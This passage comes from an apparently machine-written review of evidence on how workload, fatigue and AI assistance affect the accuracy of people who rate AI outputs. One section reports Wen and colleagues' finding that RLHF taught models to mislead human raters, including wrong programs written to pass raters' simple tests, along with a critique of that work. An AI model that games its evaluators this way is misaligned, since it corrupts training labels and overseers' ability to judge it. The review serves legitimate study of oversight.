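| Redundancy is enough | Individual accuracy may recover, but combined labels hardly change | Combined labels stay accurate as individual ones get worse |
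| Disagreement is information | Raters still disagree, and each repeats the same choices | A similar split appears in each new group of similar raters |

A mixed result is quite possible. Extra time might help raters judge long factual answers but not help them catch well-hidden lies. In that case, workload would be the limit on some tasks and ability the limit on others.

Choosing between the views depends on whether load lowers accuracy, whether AI help relieves it, whether raters' errors cancel out, and whether anyone can detect a decline. An AI assistant could reduce load by saving a rater reading time, or add to the rater's ability by supplying evidence they couldn't have found alone, but it could also pass on its own mistakes. Detection matters even if load is the main problem, because a developer can't redo the labels tired raters produced without knowing which ones they are.

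## Whether more, faster or longer work makes ratings less accurate

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies raters' workload on the same comparisons and checks the labels against trusted answers. The available evidence is one study of people judging AI outputs under time pressure, and more research on people who do similar work, such as labelling tweets, marking exams and reading mammograms.

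### Three students and a falling kappa

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets between mid-March and late May, and the software recorded the time of every label.

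The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond the 20% that people would reach by picking among the five labels at random. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, which means two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the decline.

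The students also gave the same label in longer runs over time. The average run rose from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as autopilot, a habit of repeating a label without thinking.

These runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a change in the mix of tweets could also lengthen them. If labels came in random order, the chance that a label matches the previous one would be the sum of the squared label shares. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives 0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43² ≈ 0.38, and an average run of 1 / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 1.6. The observed runs average slightly less than this at the start and slightly more at the end. A perfectly attentive student would produce runs averaging about 1.85 on a batch with 60% neutral, 30%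 negative and 10% positive tweets.

Long hours of labelling probably don't explain the decline. By the sixth batch, the median time between labels was under nine seconds. At nine seconds a tweet, a batch of 500 takes about 75 minutes, and the students spread the seventh batch over a month. The university calendar might explain the decline, since the fifth batch fell at the end of a quarter, when tests and deadlines pile up, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. The study didn't assign students heavier or lighter workloads, so their other work, boredom and fading memory of the guidelines are all possible causes.

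The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within one minute, 0.80 for gaps of a minute to an hour, also 0.80 for gaps of an hour to a day, and 0.65 for longer gaps. The researchers suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases in a similar way.

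A simpler explanation is that the students did not always work independently, although they were supposed to work separately and without access to one another's labels. If one student takes 12 seconds a tweet and another takes 13, they are a minute apart after 60 tweets. To stay within a minute on 901 tweets, the students must have kept starting together or waiting for each other, perhaps in the same room, where it would be natural to talk about the hard ones. If similar energy levels explained the agreement, it should also fade gradually as the time between labels grows to hours. Instead, it drops sharply after the first minute and then stays level for a day.

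The average gap between the students' labels of the same tweet was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last. If the students conferred early on and later stopped, the early kappas are too high, and part of the decline only reflects the end of the conferring. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.68 on the tweets that the students did not label within a minute of one another, so the real fall may have been considerably smaller than 32 points. The researchers recommend live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets together. That would probably raise agreement, whether or not it made the labels more accurate.

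The study also can't measure accuracy, because it has no reference answers. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral (1,448, against 420 between positive and neutral), and the researchers regard that boundary as truly ambiguous in Setswana political commentary. They found that longer tweets did not produce much more disagreement, but a tweet's length is a poor guide to its ambiguity. Later batches may simply have contained more borderline tweets.

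So the study is a good warning about how agreement can fall unnoticed. It is weak evidence that workload caused the fall.

### Harder outputs, same time limit

An older experiment is closer to what AI raters do, and it has reference answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge the model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage. They saw the passage and the model's argument for its choice. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

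RLHF barely improved the outputs but made them harder to judge. The question-answering part used two reward models, one trained for that task and one on general preference data.

| Task | Raters' error rate before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
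| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than tossing a coin.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and ran slightly more tests. Long hours also seem an unlikely explanation, because the 45 people in the study worked about 150 hours in total and averaged a little over three hours each.

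When checking programs, the raters could try harder and still rate less accurately. In a pilot, people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the raters relied on tests even more.

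Wen and colleagues conclude that effort did not fall, which seems right, but the time limits make it impossible to conclude that the raters lacked the ability. On the question-answering task, people used the full three minutes in both conditions. Someone who needed four minutes and someone who needed twenty would both record three, so the recorded times are a poor measure of how much work each output demanded. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the questions were within human ability, at least for a small group with plenty of time and no misleading argument in front of them. The experiment shows that harder outputs cause more errors under a fixed limit, but not how many of those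 errors a longer limit would have prevented.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to repeat the work and found a different problem, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The original code cut the passages so short during training that, in about 86–88% of examples, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the passage at all. Under those conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw it gain reward while losing accuracy.

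Wen's team replied that many companies cut long texts to save computing power. The reply appears in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. The team said it had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long articles. Some raters do work under those conditions, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention these choices.

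Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the test with human raters, so their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models more than it weakens the finding about raters. In the original study, 45 people judged the outputs and made more errors on the more persuasive ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a related pattern in another RLHF experiment, where more than 80% of a model's answers came to receive the top rating while empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more common. That experiment did not test whether people could spot the rhetoric or the unverified claims.

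### Working faster

The Setswana data don't support the idea that hurrying makes raters' labels worse, or that a fast label is more suspect than a slow one. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most steeply after their pace had levelled off. Tweets on which all three agreed had taken about as long to label as tweets on which they didn't.

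People often speed up because they have learned the job. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a paper on judging machine translations, reports that raters needed less time per segment as they went along and attributes this to practice. One rater can also be faster than another without being careless. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six dimensions. The slowest took a median of 418 seconds per pair and the fastest 108. The fastest was a professional reader with an English degree, whose pace stayed even to the end. That makes rushing less likely, but 108 seconds is short for reading 900 words and making six judgements, and the seven raters agreed poorly with one another.

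Very short and very long rating times are more informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) compares the scores that two people gave to the same AI answers. The scores differed by more than two points in about 8% of cases. In many of these cases, a rater had given several answers identical scores after a very brief look, or had taken more than 1,000 seconds, perhaps because they had stepped away.

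But everyone in these studies set their own pace. Time stamps may not distinguish a person who speeds up because the task has become easy from one who speeds up because an employer halved the time limit. The studies show that fast raters are not necessarily bad raters, but they don't show how a quota affects accuracy, because none of them imposed a faster pace on one group and compared its accuracy with another's.

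### Working longer

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) offers a much better comparison for hours on task. Its 72 raters scored recorded answers to the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, under four schedules that differed in shift length and in how long raters scored without stopping. They scored about 14,000 recordings. Because 5,446 of these had a score assigned in advance, the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

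Raters on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were, on average, more accurate, more consistent and more productive. The best schedule was a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions. Ling and colleagues describe accuracy as high overall, so the longer schedules made good scoring only somewhat worse.

Scoring a spoken answer is a lot like rating a chatbot's. In both cases, the rater repeatedly hears or reads an answer, applies written criteria and records a judgement. The main differences are that TOEFL recordings are short and that the raters didn't have to check facts. Having to check facts would probably make fatigue affect ratings more, since this is the part of the job a tired person can most easily skip.

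Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), however, found that the accuracy of crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, changed little as they repeated the same task for weeks. The researchers had expected quality to fall. Their paper, *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed about nine million image annotations. Accuracy went from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end for workers who described images, and from 88.4% to 87.5% for those who wrote questions and answers. In the task most like rating, workers checked other people's questions and answers, 50 at a time, and their agreement with the majority went from 88.1% to 89.0%. The busiest 1% of image describers had worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

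The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,134 workers and varied the quality required for acceptance. Workers who fell below the standard tended to leave. Stricter standards did not make people work harder, and looser ones did not make them slack off. A worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last tasks with an average error of 3.4%.

That tendency to leave is also the main reason for caution. The averages leave out anyone who grew tired or careless early and quit, because they cover only people who completed at least 100 tasks. Among the checkers, that was 177 out of 3,913. Workers also had two and a half hours for a description task that took about four minutes, so they could take a long break in the middle of one. Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each person's stay on the task, and on that scale a worker who was careless every evening and fresh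 every morning would look steady. The image descriptions did become slightly more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from about 82% to 78%.

The two studies can be reconciled. People who can stop when they like seem to stay accurate for weeks, while people on a fixed schedule do worse when it is long. Many AI raters are somewhere in between. They can often log off, but tasks may expire, and after unpaid waiting it is hard to turn down work when it arrives.

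Some projects limit the daily load because of what raters report. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 Bengali memes, set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day, with breaks every 45 to 50 minutes, after annotators reported that beyond this their attention faded and they found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge. At six or seven hours a day, that is eight or nine minutes a meme, so even unhurried work can tire people. The annotators' report is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of errors.

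Long sequences can also move judgements in one direction. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that university assignments graded later in a sequence received lower scores and more negative, less polite comments. According to ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment*, the first ten assignments scored around 3.5 points out of 100 higher than those in positions 50 to 60. The grading software usually sorted students by surname, so those near the end of the alphabet received lower scores. Among the few graders who worked from Z to A, this disadvantage was almost exactly reversed, which is good evidence that it was caused by position rather than by some difference between the students.

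Paired comparisons give reward labels some protection against the same problem, because a grader who has become three points harsher is harsher towards both answers and still prefers the better one. Scores given to one answer at a time have no such protection. Comparisons lose it too if tiredness changes what the rater pays attention to. A rater who stops checking sources late in the day will begin to favour whichever answer sounds better.

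The change in the grades may not be due to fatigue, either. Reading forty essays changes a grader's idea of what a normal essay is. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this kind of shift in a task so short that tiredness could hardly matter. People trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal, scoring each step between −50 and 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. Trainers whose dog had behaved badly earlier gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, while those whose dog had already been taking the route gave it −18.3. Raters who get used to better models may become stricter in the same way, and a developer comparing this year's ratings with last year's could mistake higher standards for fatigue.

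### Dull work and rare faults

Research on monotony goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one, and their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's claim about monitoring a quiet display is based on it.

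The decrement is harder to find outside the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues looked through more than 600 studies for *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) and found only four done in real working conditions. The wartime radar report found a decrement, while a later study of 16 radar operators found none. In the third study, airport screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes caught as many planted threats as those who stopped after 20. The fourth, of Norwegian mammograms, found a small decline.

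In their own study, which was far larger than most, they analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, each examined by two of 360 experts. The share of cancers that the experts caught did not change over as many as 200 women's mammograms without a real break, which took most of them more than two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the data, the two experts read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders and both showed the same trend, so the trend was not simply due to easier cases coming last.

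The Norwegian results are less reassuring. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that a radiologist flagged, fell from 88.6% at the 10th position in a batch to 87.7% at the 60th and 85.9% at the 150th. Radiologists therefore missed 27 more of every 1,000 cancers at the 150th position than at the 10th. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The figures leave out cancers missed by both radiologists who read the same images. Faster reading accounted for only an estimated 17% of the decline in sensitivity.

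Both groups of radiologists became more reluctant to raise an alarm as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this did not harm the English experts' results because they began each session by calling back many women with only slight signs of disease. Readers who are stricter from the start raise fewer of these doubtful alarms, so some of the alarms they drop later will be real cancers.

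The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, may help explain this reluctance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour the explanation that people stop searching sooner, because they so seldom find anything, and demand stronger evidence before they report a find. Their ability to tell a cancer from healthy tissue need not change. In the English data, screening found cancer in 0.82% of women. Backmann and colleagues think that a long run of healthy women may lower a radiologist's expectations further, which would make a small vigilance decrement and a small low-prevalence effect look much the same.

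How far this applies to raters depends on what they are looking for. Dangerous actions in agent transcripts may be as rare as cancers in screening, but a rater who only has to pick the better of two answers isn't looking for something rare.

Ordinary comparisons can also require raters to look for rare errors, though. Suppose one answer has a serious factual error in 4% of pairs, and the rater would find it by checking. After a long run of clean answers, the rater stops checking and judges by style. They then pick the right answer in those pairs only about half the time, which lowers their overall accuracy by just two percentage points, and a developer might not notice. Yet the labels for those pairs are the ones that teach the model not to invent facts. As models make fewer errors, there will be fewer such labels, and raters will have less reason to check. This is reasoning by analogy, since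 none of these studies measured the effect in people comparing texts.

Working faster may reduce accuracy more for text than for mammograms. Experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether a medical image contains something abnormal, which may be why reading faster reduced the English radiologists' accuracy so little, but a rater can't spot a false date in the sixth paragraph of a text at a glance. However, text is more varied and interesting than a clock hand, so raters' attention may fade more slowly. Those who wrote to researchers about fading attention were labelling memes for six hours rather than half an hour.

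### How much each source of workload explains

The best evidence is that longer hours make ratings less accurate, because Ling and colleagues compared work schedules and checked the scores against known answers. The effect seems modest, and results from crowd workers suggest that letting raters stop when they choose removes much of it. The next best evidence is that raters make more mistakes on harder items. Wen and colleagues measured raters' errors on real AI outputs, but they kept the time limit fixed and trained the model in an unusual way.

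Many raters complain about time pressure, but there is little evidence on how it affects accuracy. Someone given three minutes for a passage that takes 15 minutes to read is bound to miss things. But no study here gave some raters more time than others on the same items, so we don't know how much an extra minute would improve accuracy. When raters choose their own pace, a high number of items per hour is not in itself a sign of inaccurate ratings.

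The case that monotony makes ratings less accurate is an argument by analogy. Laboratory studies have long established that monotony worsens performance, but studies of people at work disagree about whether the same happens there, and all the workplace studies concern people searching images or screens.

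## What happens when AI takes the easy items or helps with the hard ones

Developers can lighten raters' work by having an AI system handle the items it can rate with high confidence and leave the rest to people, or by having it help people with the items they still rate. Engineers had tried similar arrangements with pilots and operators before 1983, and the studies Bainbridge reviewed give reason to doubt that computer aid always makes a job easier.

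In a study that Ephrath described at a 1980 symposium, operators performed worse with a computer's help. They made the decisions anyway, so checking the computer was extra work. Ephrath and Young found that people managed a single control loop (one quantity, such as a temperature, that has to stay near its target) better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. Bainbridge inferred that computer help is most useful when workload is high.

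Workload may also change how people use the aid. Sinaiko observed in 1972 that people with light loads gave the computer most of the responsibility for assigning tasks, while people with heavy loads overrode it much more often. This is weak evidence about raters, because Bainbridge quotes only one sentence from Sinaiko and gives no figures, but it is a reason not to assume that busy raters accept more of an AI's suggestions.

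### Sending people only the uncertain items

Confidence-based routing means accepting the AI's rating where the AI is confident and sending the rest to people. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference answer.

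The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If 30 of 33 runs returned "accurate", the confidence was 91%, and if 19 did, it was 58%.

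Finally, the researchers chose a confidence threshold of 62%. They accepted the AI's verdict when confidence was above that and otherwise used the majority vote of the people who had rated the sentence, usually five or six.

| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Human majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
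| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The middle row follows from the other two. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the uncertain sentences, so they were better there. Using each where it was stronger raised combined accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct labels than the AI produced alone. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

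The human majority was 71.3% accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences, compared with 80.6% on the full set. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the full set, which would make the drop larger.) People did worse on the 280 because those sentences were harder to check, not because the raters were tired. The 475 people in this experiment rated easy and hard sentences mixed together, and the researchers applied the threshold to their ratings afterwards. Fatigue therefore affected both figures alike, unless the hard sentences happened to come late in people's sessions.

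If a developer introduced this kind of routing, the measured accuracy of human ratings would immediately drop by nine points, even though no rater had become worse and the combined labels had improved. The developer could easily mistake the drop for a decline in rater quality.

Bainbridge made a stronger claim, that taking away the easy parts of a job makes the remaining parts harder than they were before. To test this, researchers would have to give one group the 280 sentences mixed with easy ones and another group only hard ones, then compare the two groups' accuracy on the 280. The DeepMind researchers unintentionally came close to doing this. In a second wave of experiments, people saw only the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, and those without AI help were right in 67.3% of their ratings of the 280. But this figure isn't comparable to the 71.3%, because it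 is an average over individual ratings, while the 71.3% is for majority votes, which tend to be more accurate.

In a third wave, people rated the full set again, and individual accuracy on the 280 rose to 74.1%. The return of the easy sentences might have helped, but practice is at least as good an explanation, because individual accuracy on the full set also rose, from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third.

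People also worked more slowly, completing about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave and about 14 in the second. Difficulty was only part of the reason, since most groups in the second wave also had AI material to read, and the rate was 13 an hour in the third wave even though the easy sentences were back. Still, an employer who kept a time limit set for a mixed queue after introducing routing could leave raters with much too little time.

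Routing also determines which AI errors people never check. The published figures imply that the AI rater mislabeled about 236 sentences, and that only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. The AI was confident about the remaining 125 or so, and more than half of its errors would have gone into the final labels without a human check, however careful the raters were.

### Evidence, verdicts and over-reliance

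The second wave also tested whether the AI rater could help people with the uncertain sentences. The researchers split the raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. This table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
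|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and very badly when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI assistant's mistakes when the rater would have judged correctly alone. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than without help.

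Showing raters only the search results and evidence was the one form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest the evidence may still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees that a cited source gives a different date can correct the AI, but may stop checking if given a fluent explanation of why the AI's date is right.

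Neither warnings nor money stopped raters from relying too much on the AI. The screens included several warnings that the AI's output could be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who was right at least 80% of the time, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes. The bonus seemed to help people who worked alone. Their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, although this difference was only just statistically significant. Extra effort may therefore help somewhat, but less once a rater has seen a persuasive wrong answer.

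Another group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but the researchers suspect that many gave up on the text because there was so much of it.

Every form of help made people slower. Search results without selected evidence took the most time and did not significantly change accuracy. Ephrath's operators had a similar problem because the aid gave them more to check. An assistant that saves a developer money by improving labels may still make each label more work.

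The researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But this experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first wave, when raters had less practice. In the third wave, combined accuracy was 90.3% when items were routed to practised raters without help and 90.5% when those raters had evidence. Practice may therefore account for at least half of the two-point gain.

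By the third wave, the assistant no longer helped. Showing evidence made no significant difference, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The raters had become better at the task, so the assistant could correct fewer of their errors, and following it put more of their correct answers at risk. A developer could therefore get a good result when testing an assistant on new raters, then make the same raters less accurate by using it a few months later.

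### Eight kinds of judgement

Shi and colleagues tried assistance and routing on a much wider range of judgements and got worse results. Rishub Jain, who led the project, was also joint first author on the DeepMind study, so the differing results don't come from rival groups. The project's 3,957 items came from eight datasets, which covered factual questions, unsafe plans, deception, cultural knowledge and other subjects.

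The 416 raters worked without help or with one of two assistants. Anthropic's Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short rationale, but didn't show the model's confidence. Google's Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the others for the rater. In both cases, the rater made the final judgement.

On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the shortlist. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. On the questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the shortlist and 11.5 points with the subtasks.

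Raters' overall accuracy barely changed with the shortlist, going from 62.5% to 61.7%, because a gain on some items nearly cancelled out a loss on others. On the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, accuracy rose 7.3 points, which added 4.8 points to the total. On the other 34.7%, it fell 16.1 points, which took away 5.6. A developer who already has Sonnet's answers benefits from the raters only when they catch its wrong ones, and with the shortlist they caught far fewer.

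Letting raters choose from a list of AI answers did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. On questions about whether a model was lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see Sonnet's ranking. The subtasks often left people with little to do except review. For example, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural knowledge questions.

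One item shows how assistance can undo the benefit of routing. A trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's shortlist favoured the opposite answer, and all three raters who saw it chose that answer, though they reported less confidence on average than the unassisted raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to a person, which would have corrected the error if that person had worked alone, but not if they had seen the shortlist.

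As far as the study's records show, participants were not randomly assigned to the three conditions. The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate online studies, and some groups were small. Only 11 people judged the unsafe plans without help. If the unassisted raters were better to begin with, the assisted groups would look worse than they should. But weaker raters would normally do worse on every kind of question, and the assisted groups did better where the model was right. One would expect this pattern if people were moving towards the model's answers, even if the estimated size of the effect is wrong.

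On the cultural questions, the researchers' software initially discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the ratings made with subtasks, because that screen restricted what people could enter. When the researchers recovered the missing ratings, most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on those questions disappeared.

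Routing did little better than assistance. In principle it could have helped a lot, because people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items. A perfect router, which would choose the right answer whenever either source had it, would have been right on 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, even the best of several routing rules for each combination averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone.

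A router needs to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time. For Gemini the figure is 68%, and chance would give 50%. Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers sampled it on 39 unsafe plans that people had judged correctly, so a router that measured confidence by agreement among those samples kept the wrong answer.

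### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' findings on assistance conflict less than they first appear to. Both assistants in the later study showed raters the model's answers, and the DeepMind researchers had also found that people followed wrong verdicts shown with reasoning or confidence scores. The later study did not test evidence without a verdict, the one form of help that had worked. Shi and colleagues call it a promising starting point for future work.

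The later assistants also had no access to web search. On the factual questions, Sonnet's shortlist reduced the raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. A rater can check a quotation from a web page even if the AI has misunderstood it, but a shortlist of guesses from memory gives the rater nothing to check. It isn't known how many raters searched the web themselves.

The difference in routing results is real and has several possible explanations. The DeepMind team used a model trained for one task, measured its confidence with up to 50 samples per sentence, and chose the threshold on the test sentences. The later study's test was harder and more realistic. It used general-purpose models, relied mostly on stated confidence or agreement among five samples, and fitted its routing rules on one set of items before testing them on others.

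The kind of judgement probably matters too. A person with a search engine can check whether a sentence is true without relying on the AI, but it is less clear how they should check whether a model is lying. In the later study, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy from about 81% to about 86% on factual questions, the task most like the DeepMind one. On deception and unsafe plans, the routers missed many of the corrections that people could have made.

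The choice of items also affects how harmful an assistant looks. The DeepMind results on over-reliance cover only sentences where the AI was unsure. The results from Shi and colleagues also cover questions on which the models were confidently wrong, and a confident error may come with a more convincing argument. Routing would keep many of those questions away from people, so part of the measured harm would not occur in a system that used it. When Shi and colleagues combined routing with assistance, however, the assistance still reduced accuracy by 7.2 points on the shortlisted items that Sonnet got wrong.

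An AI rater stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro might do at least as well as people on every group of items. The later study, which used newer models, gives some reason to doubt that this has happened yet. Unassisted people were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. The two models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's mistakes. People who see an AI's answer first lose some of that advantage.

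### Routing that allows for fatigue

Both studies routed items as if a person's accuracy depended only on the item, but it may also depend on how many items the person has already handled. Decades ago, engineers considered a version of this problem. In an experiment by Chu and Rouse that Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions when one task was waiting and the operator was controlling by hand, or when three tasks were waiting and an autopilot was on.

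Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let human accuracy change during a session. Their system keeps a count, n, of the items a person has handled. Each item that goes to the person adds one, and items that the AI handles add nothing. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)².

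After the peak it declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (n − n_mid))).

Here n_peak is the number of items at which the person is most accurate, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's settings and a session of 200 items, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 items, falls to 85% after 75 and about 72% after 100, and then levels off at 70%.

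Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of getting an item right. The system should send that item to a person who has handled 10 items but not to one who has handled 100, whereas an ordinary router would treat the two people the same. Each item a person handles also makes them less accurate later, so it can be better to let the AI make a slightly worse decision on an easy item and save the person for a hard one. The system learns this trade-off through reinforcement learning, with upper and lower limits on the share of items sent to people.

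Zhang and colleagues compared their system with four others on four sets of images. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of the work, from all human to all AI. On small photographs in 100 categories, their system scored 74.0, compared with 71.0 for the best alternative. On the other three sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

These tests used simulated people who followed the fatigue curve. The results show that a system designed for people who tire does well when they tire roughly as expected, but not that real people tire that way. On the 100-category photographs, simulated accuracy eventually fell to between 40% and 50%, a far steeper decline than most of the workplace studies found. The one check against real data used a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Of the two much larger mammogram studies, the Norwegian one found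 a far smaller decline and the English one found none.

The researchers also acknowledge that their count treats every item as equally tiring. That assumption is least suitable when routing works as intended, because people are then left with the demanding items. Someone who has checked 30 difficult research reports may be more tired than someone who has compared 100 short replies. The model also omits any lasting effect of practice, although practice accounted for the largest change in the DeepMind raters' accuracy.

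Rating a pair of answers is usually not urgent, so a tired rater can often take a break instead of passing the item to the AI. Fatigue-aware routing makes most sense where deadlines don't allow breaks, or where a developer needs to decide how many difficult items to put in one shift.

### Letting human labels guide the AI

Routing gives people the items the AI finds difficult. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided the work differently in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They assembled 40 million pairs of answers and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. People carefully labelled a relatively small set of pairs, and language models used those labels as examples when judging other pairs.

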